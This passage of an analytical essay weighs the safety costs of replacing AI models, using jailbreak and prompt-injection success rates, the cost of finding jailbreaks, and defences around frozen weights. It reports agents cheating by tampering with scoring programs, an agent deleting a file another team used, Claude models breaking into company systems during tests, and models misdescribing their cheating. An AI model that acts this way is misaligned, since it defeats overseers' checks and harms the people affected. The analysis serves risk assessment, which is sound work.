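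Schneier calls this an optimistic view and lists reasons it could prove wrong. AI-written programs are currently full of vulnerabilities, many "instant" programs will stay in use for a long time, and people will share some of them in libraries that attackers can download. Nobody knows yet how good AI will become at writing secure code, or how quickly it can produce reliable patches. Old software that nobody can patch, such as the software in many industrial machines, would remain the easiest target.

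The argument applies poorly to large AI models, even though companies replace them quickly. A new model is a mass-market product from its first day, and anyone with an account can start probing it. Attackers don't need to see the weights to find a jailbreak, and a jailbreak that works for one attacker will probably work for others. Fast replacement does limit how long each weakness lasts, but it doesn't provide the secrecy and variety that Schneier's scenario largely depends on. Schneier also doubts that anyone will ever solve prompt injection. If he is right, the newest model will have that weakness too.

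Stenberg would rather polish old code indefinitely than throw it away. Two Rust rewrites of curl appeared in autumn 2026, one of them made with AI agents for $8,600. In the roughly three weeks those agents worked, the original project fixed about 200 bugs, and the copy had none of those fixes. Rust would have prevented 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and Stenberg reckons a Rust version would still have had the other 67. That assumes the rewrite reproduces curl's other mistakes, which is plausible when agents translate existing code and work until it passes the existing tests. Android gained far more from Rust because memory errors made up a much larger share of its vulnerabilities.

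### Newer attackers against older models

To run the equivalent experiment on a language model, researchers would freeze a model at release, attack it every few months with the best attacker available, and plot the success rate. Few such results have been published. The closest is OpenAI's test on GPT-5.1, in which the later GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than human red-teamers did. The result shows that a low attack success rate against one attacker is little guarantee against the next, but it doesn't measure how fast a model weakens with age, because the attackers changed from people to a machine.

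Franco doesn't report a run of the newer attacker on Fable 5. That would have been a cleaner comparison, because it would have shown how much easier three months of progress by attackers had made it to break an unchanged Claude model.

Some older models have continued to resist attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 was about two months old when it resisted every combination of techniques that Timm and colleagues tried. But two months is a short time, and those attacks did not adapt to the model's replies.

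An unchanged model would become cheaper to attack even if nobody invented a better method. Timm and colleagues estimated that a random search for a universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $278. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that two years after a given level of AI performance debuts, its price falls by a factor of 4.7 a year. If the whole cost of the search fell at that rate, it would be about $59 after one year and $13 after two. The real fall would be smaller, because part of the money pays for queries to the target model, and the model's owner sets the price of those.

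Attackers also publish their methods. An expert may need seven hours to find the first jailbreak of a well-defended model, but others can then use the published method against the same weights in minutes. Similarly, whenever curl's maintainers announce a fix, people with AI tools immediately look for gaps in it or for related mistakes.

As newer models overtake an old one, fewer people want what they could get by jailbreaking it, which gives it some protection. This helps less against prompt injection, because those attackers want the user's data or money and care more about who uses the model than how capable it is.

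### Which defences a developer can update

A developer that keeps a model's weights frozen can still strengthen the system around them.

| Defence | Can the developer update it without retraining the model? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier on requests and replies | Yes | Covers only the subjects in its rules |
| Probe that reads the model's internal state | Yes | Weak against attackers who adapt to it |
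| Standing instructions to the model | Yes | The model may not follow them |
| Limits on an agent's tools and permissions | Yes | The agent can do less for its user |
| Monitoring and closing of accounts | Yes | May act only after an attack has worked |
| The model's own refusals | No | – |
| The model's ability to tell its user's instructions from text it reads | No | – |

Anthropic relied on such an outer layer when it added a classifier against one technique before restoring access to Fable 5. Schneier suggests a similar defense for old software that nobody can patch, in which AI scans incoming data and blocks attacks before they reach the program.

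Probes are easier to maintain on a frozen model. Updates make probes less accurate because they change the internal activations that the probes read. If the model stays the same, a developer can add each newly discovered attack to a probe's training examples without having to adapt the probe to new activations. The false-alarm threshold also needs less adjustment, though the false-alarm rate can still drift if people start using the model for different things.

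Outer layers work best against jailbreaks on a few well-defined subjects, such as biological weapons. They are a poorer substitute for retraining when the threat is prompt injection, because a malicious instruction can look ordinary. A request to forward a document is harmful if it comes from a web page rather than the user, but a filter that checks only the wording may not be able to distinguish the two cases. A developer can make the agent ask for confirmation before it acts, but the model itself will still be as easy to mislead as it was at release.

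Further training would address the weakness directly, but it would also change the model and could undo earlier repairs.

### Copies that nobody repairs

When a company withdraws a model that runs only on its own servers, outsiders can no longer attack it. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, stays in circulation. Its developer can take down the download page and publish a better version, but cannot alter the copies people already have.

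Software has had this problem for a long time. Stenberg (2026) describes a meeting with a large American power infrastructure company that had found an old, vulnerable copy of libcurl on its Windows machines and wanted help upgrading it. He had to refuse because another application had installed the file, and only whoever built that copy could safely replace it. Thousands of Windows applications use libcurl, and one computer may hold several copies of different ages, each with its own known flaws.

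The risk from an old open-weight model depends a good deal on who runs it. A business that uses one to answer customers' emails wants to resist prompt injection, and can add its own filters or move to a newer model if it knows about the danger. Somebody who downloaded the model to get forbidden answers will do neither, and can also train the refusals away. Old models can also be harmful. Lbath and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026, built complete attacks on browser software in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. If its developer withdrew GLM-5.3, every existing copy would keep that ability, and any jailbreak that people discovered later would work on every unchanged copy.

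## Weighing lost hardening against what a newer model brings

A developer that keeps an old model in service leaves it facing better attackers every month, while one that replaces it may lose repairs. To choose, the developer has to compare what each model would do over the same period. A simple formula for the harm is

expected harm = (attempts × success rate × damage per success) + unprompted harm.

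The part in brackets is misuse through jailbreaks or prompt injections. Unprompted harm is damage the model does when nobody is attacking it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a safety test in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Replacing a model is worthwhile if it adds more benefit than harm.

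| Term | Meaning | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How often people attack the model in the period | The developer, roughly, from its logs |
| Success rate | The share of those attempts that succeed | Testers, using their own attacks |
| Damage per success | The average harm that follows a successful attack | Nobody so far |
| Unprompted harm | Damage from lapses that no attacker caused | Testers can measure how often lapses occur, but not what they cost |
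| Benefit | The value of what people do with the model | Partly visible in prices and test scores |

### Attempts, successes and damage

The number of attempts depends on how many people use a model and how many of them want to misuse it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. Attackers' skill also matters. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in its red-teaming competitions, and that about a quarter of them (1,179) produced all 157,308 successes, an average of 133 each. A release that attracts a few hundred more skilled attackers could therefore do more harm than one that attracts many thousands of curious users.

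Multiplying attempts by a success rate also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, just over half of the successful adaptive searches against each Fable model succeeded at the first step, so an attacker who doubles the effort on one request won't double the successes.

The success rate is the easiest term to measure, but its meaning depends on what testers count as success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists four possibilities: a breach of policy, a reply that isn't a refusal, useful help towards a forbidden goal, or proof that the task was completed. No single definition suits every kind of harm. An abusive message does harm as soon as the model writes it, whereas instructions for a crime can do harm only if they are correct and usable. A single rate for both would combine events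 that do very different amounts of damage.

The comparison depends most on damage per success, which is also its least understood term. Damage per success probably rises with capability, since a better model gives an attacker better help. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that jailbreaks reduced test performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort. The help an attacker receives may therefore improve faster than the model does.

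Real-world damage is harder to find in the data. Stewart's newsletter cites Epoch AI figures in which cyber incidents stayed flat after Fable 5's release. That is mildly reassuring, but a count of incidents does not measure their severity, and victims may not discover a break-in until months later.

### Working the formula with published rates

The success rates for Anthropic's three models can go into the formula. Suppose attempts stay the same and each newer model does 1.5 times as much damage per success as the one before it. The 1.5 is invented.

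| Step | Success rate | Ratio of new to old | Misuse harm if damage per success rises 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 5.76% → 2.72% | 0.47 | 0.71 of its former level |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 2.72% → 8.19% | 3.0 | 4.5 times its former level |

In the first step, the fall in successes outweighs the extra damage per success, so misuse harm falls. Harm would rise only if damage per success grew more than 2.1 times (5.76 / 2.72). In the second step, successes and damage per success both rise, and damage per success would have to fall by two thirds to keep misuse harm level.

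The 4.5 is an upper estimate, because Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacking model than Fable 5 did. If the newer attacker explained the whole rise in successful attacks, misuse harm would go up by only the invented 1.5. A developer choosing in September between keeping Fable 5 and releasing Fable 5.1 would face September's attackers either way, so it needs to know how often those attackers succeed against each model, and Fable 5's results against June's attackers are out of date.

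The study tested the models without the filters and monitoring of a finished product. Those safeguards would lower all the rates, but if they lowered both rates in a ratio by the same proportion, the ratio would not change.

A single multiplier also hides differences between kinds of harm. The study reports the number of successes in each of its ten categories, so the categories can be weighted. All the weights in the table below are invented. Fable 5's misuse harm is set at 1 in each row, and damage per success within a category is assumed to be the same for all three models.

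| Damage per success | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in every category | 2.1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Ten times higher in cybersecurity | 4.6 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Ten times higher in cybersecurity and child safety | 3.1 | 1 | 1.8 |

Fable 5 ranks first in every row. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 switch places once cybersecurity counts for more, because Opus 4.8 was weak there and Fable 5.1 was not. Someone who worries mainly about hacking should therefore prefer Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, even though it let through more attacks in total. This means two people who accept the same test results can disagree about whether a release made things worse, and more red-teaming would not settle their disagreement.

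### Harm that nobody asked for

Red-teaming against jailbreaks does little to stop an agent that misbehaves unprompted. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker also includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

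| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google released Gemini 4 Neon eleven weeks after Gemini 3.8 Flash. The drop from 62.8% to 8.0% could reflect model size as much as progress between generations, because Flash models are small and Neon may be much larger. A customer who needs a small model would not get the benefit by waiting for a newer large one.

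Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 make a fairer comparison because they belong to the same line and came out 60 days apart. The rate fell by about 70% between them. The figures are imprecise because there were so few scenarios, but Opus 5's rate of 14.1% is well outside the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 (1.2% to 7.8%). Opus 5's rate is uncertain too, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

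Newer models do not always cheat less. The UK's AI Security Institute gave successive OpenAI models 475 runs each on cybersecurity tasks and counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went beyond the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences that small could easily be chance, so the three releases show no clear improvement. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute attributes much of the behaviour to how a company trains its models, including alignment training. If so, a change in training can make cheating worse, just as it can undo an earlier fix. The company also can't rely on asking the model, because the institute found that models described their own cheating as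 wrong less than half the time.

A cheating rate still doesn't measure harm, because most lapses do little harm and a few do a great deal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users have reported publicly. An automated classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate how often lapses occur.

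The four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests are at the other extreme. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts for more cases, which found none as bad. Four in 481 million is a tiny fraction, but the transcripts came mostly from the company's own tests and training, and a single break-in can do more damage than thousands of deleted files. The models in the four cases were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

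Whether a fall in unprompted harm makes up for lost hardening depends on how large each kind of harm was to begin with. Suppose a release multiplied misuse harm by 4.5, as in the worst case above, and cut unprompted harm by 71%, as Opus 5.5's cheating rate might suggest. Total harm would stay the same if unprompted harm had started at about five times misuse harm (3.5 / 0.71 ≈ 4.9). The two changes come from different models, so the example doesn't describe an actual release. A ratio of five seems unlikely for a chatbot that only answers questions, but the ratio may be higher for an agent that runs unattended inside a company where all the users are employees.

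### What newer models bring

Epoch AI has measured one benefit of newer models, their lower cost. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats Roodman's main example. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam with OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question.

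If the trend continues, users who go without new models for *t* years end up paying 13^*t* times as much as they need to for the same performance:

| Delay | Cost of the same performance, compared with no delay |
|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3 times |
| 70 days | 1.6 times |
| Six months | 3.6 times |
| One year | 13 times |

The table assumes that the developer's prices follow the trend, which describes the cheapest model on the whole market at each date. Many users would lose little money by waiting six weeks, such as someone who spends $5 a month on a model, but a company that spends $5 million would lose a noticeable amount. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that AI prices have fallen four times as fast as those of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as those of computing power, so delay costs more than it would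 with most products.

Comparing models by the price of equal performance leaves out whatever the old model could not do at any price. Mythos Preview, for example, found far more vulnerabilities in Firefox than Opus 4.6 had. That kind of capability increases the damage an attacker can do with a jailbroken model, but it also lets defenders repair software that the attacker would otherwise have broken into.

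The benefits and harms also fall on different people. The developer earns the revenue, and its customers get the cheaper, better model. People defrauded with the model's help may never have used it. A developer that weighs only its customers' interests will release too early, even if it reads every test result correctly.

A single release can bring both gains and losses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares it with Opus 5. The new model was better at coding, mathematics and long professional tasks, and matched or beat Opus 5 on every cybersecurity test reported. In long conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without its production safeguards, it helped with legitimate security work most often of the models compared, but also refused malicious requests least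 often. It matched or beat Opus 5 on each prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Anthropic dealt with part of this through safeguards separate from the model's weights. It gave Opus 5.5 the biological safeguards it had already used for Fable 5 and 5.1, and set its cybersecurity classifiers to block more than they needed to until it could reduce their false alarms. It thus accepted refusing some harmless requests temporarily to offset the greater damage each successful attack could do.

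### Release policies

Developers have more options than releasing a model or holding it back.

| Policy | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Longer intervals between releases | Each model's repairs, for longer; more time to test the next one | Users wait for cheaper and better models |
| Old and new models side by side | The old model's repairs, for users who choose it | Computing capacity; attackers can choose too |
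| Staged release | Safety during the period when the new model's weaknesses are least known | A slower launch; small groups find fewer problems |
| Long-supported versions | Repairs in the weights, and customers' own tests | Ageing defences; upkeep of several versions |
| Fresh tests with a limit on regressions | Whatever the tests cover | Testers' time; false alarms |

Longer intervals between releases help mainly by allowing more time for testing, which has become short. Repairs that don't carry over to the next model are still lost, but each model spends more of its life with its known flaws repaired. That advantage shrinks if attackers improve faster than the developer makes repairs.

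Offering two models side by side helps jailbreakers, who can choose which one to attack, but it can help defend against prompt injections, where the victim chooses the model. Jailbreaks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Based on the study's counts, an attacker who picked the weaker of the two in each category would succeed 9.6% of the time, and one who chose request by request would do better still. A business whose agent reads strangers' emails, however, can stay with whichever version resists injections better. Keeping the old model available therefore makes more sense for workplace agents than for public chatbots.

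In 2019, OpenAI used **staged release** to publish GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest and watching for misuse in between. Companies that keep their weights private now use the term for opening a finished model to a few users first. In terms of the formula, this limits attempts on the new model while the success rate is still uncertain. Suppose 1% of users get the new model for a month and it turns out to be three times as easy to break. If attackers are spread evenly among users, misuse rises by 2% that month instead of 200%, assuming damage per success stays the same. But a developer that admits only trusted customers will learn little about attacks, because those customers seldom attack, so the first group should include paid red-teamers.

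The case for staging is weaker when a release is only slightly more capable than the last, and when the developer has already tested it well, but few outsiders can tell whether either is true.

Some ordinary software has long-supported versions, and Firefox's extended-support releases are a good example to follow. An AI developer can similarly keep updating the classifiers around an old model, but retraining its weights may disturb earlier repairs that customers rely on. The old model also falls behind on price, and by the end of a year its users may be paying several times more than they need to.

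**A limit on regressions** means that the developer tests each new version with newly made attacks and holds it back if the success rate in any category rises by more than a set amount. Choosing the amount is difficult. Cisco's researchers proposed three percentage points. That limit would have flagged seven of the ten categories in the Fable comparison, including crime and economic harm, but not cybersecurity, where the rate rose from 0.28% to 1.17%. A limit based on ratios, such as a doubling, would have flagged cybersecurity, though the ratio is imprecise because there were only 4 successes against Fable 5 and 17 against Fable 5.1. A ratio is the better rule for categories in which a single success could be disastrous, but it needs far more attempts than testers usually make.

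Testing many subjects also produces false alarms. The study divides its requests into 55 subcategories. If nothing had changed and each subcategory had a 5% chance of appearing to fail, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would appear to fail. A developer would have to retest the flagged subcategories with fresh attacks before delaying a release. Retesting takes a few days if the developer has planned for it and much longer if not.

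These policies work well together. A company could release a new model to a small group while it finishes the fresh tests, keep the old model for agents that read untrusted text, and withdraw the old model from the public chatbot once the new one passes them.

### Relying on an earlier model's evaluation

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, normally calls for testing by independent outside evaluators. It makes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that the developer has good grounds to regard as acceptably safe.

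To use the exception, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause a large-scale risk. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on quick tests of the relevant dangerous abilities. No known change, in the safeguards or anything else, may be one that could be expected to raise the risk.

The second condition excludes most flagship releases, because they are marketed as more capable. It suits a smaller model in the same family, such as Gemini 3 Flash, and adequately accounts for the damage each successful attack does.

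The exception is weaker on the success rate of jailbreaks, because two models can have equal abilities but very different resistance to them, and quick capability tests would not reveal the difference. The third condition covers lost safeguards only if somebody knows they are lost, and nobody would know that a repair had been lost without retesting it. A developer could close most of this gap with little effort by keeping its old attacks and rerunning them before claiming the exception.

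### If users move to rivals

A common objection to this caution is that it could increase total harm. If one developer delays a release, its users may switch to a rival's less-tested model.

Rivals are close behind the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a home graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less, and inferred that a company would struggle to keep its market position if it stopped improving its models. Tabarrok thinks open models are less of a threat than they look, because the leading companies' models keep getting cheaper as well as better. But this supports releasing often, since a company that stops releasing loses that protection.

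Some alternatives are also much less safe. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives Gray Swan's figures for prompt injection. Across 15 different attacks, the chance that at least one would work was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A business that moved its email agent from Argon to Kimi because Google was slow would lose far more in security than it gained.

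The objection is much weaker for jailbreaks. People who want forbidden answers can already use whichever model is easiest to jailbreak, whether or not one developer delays a release. The delay keeps them from using a new and stronger model that might be easy to break. The users who switch models because of a delay are mostly honest, so the extra harm comes through prompt injection and unprompted lapses.

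Whether that outweighs the gain depends on how many users move. Suppose the harm per user is 1 with the old model, 1.5 with a hasty replacement and 3 with the rival's model. If a share *x* of users leave during a delay, the average harm is (1 − *x*) + 3*x*, or 1 + 2*x*, which stays below 1.5 as long as fewer than a quarter leave. These numbers are invented, but a quarter of users is a lot to lose in six weeks, particularly when businesses have to retest their own products before switching, though losing that many over a year is quite possible.

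The objection therefore applies much more to long delays by a single company than to a few weeks of extra testing. It also loses most of its force if rivals have to meet the same standard, so a developer worried about being undercut has good reason to support rules that bind everyone.
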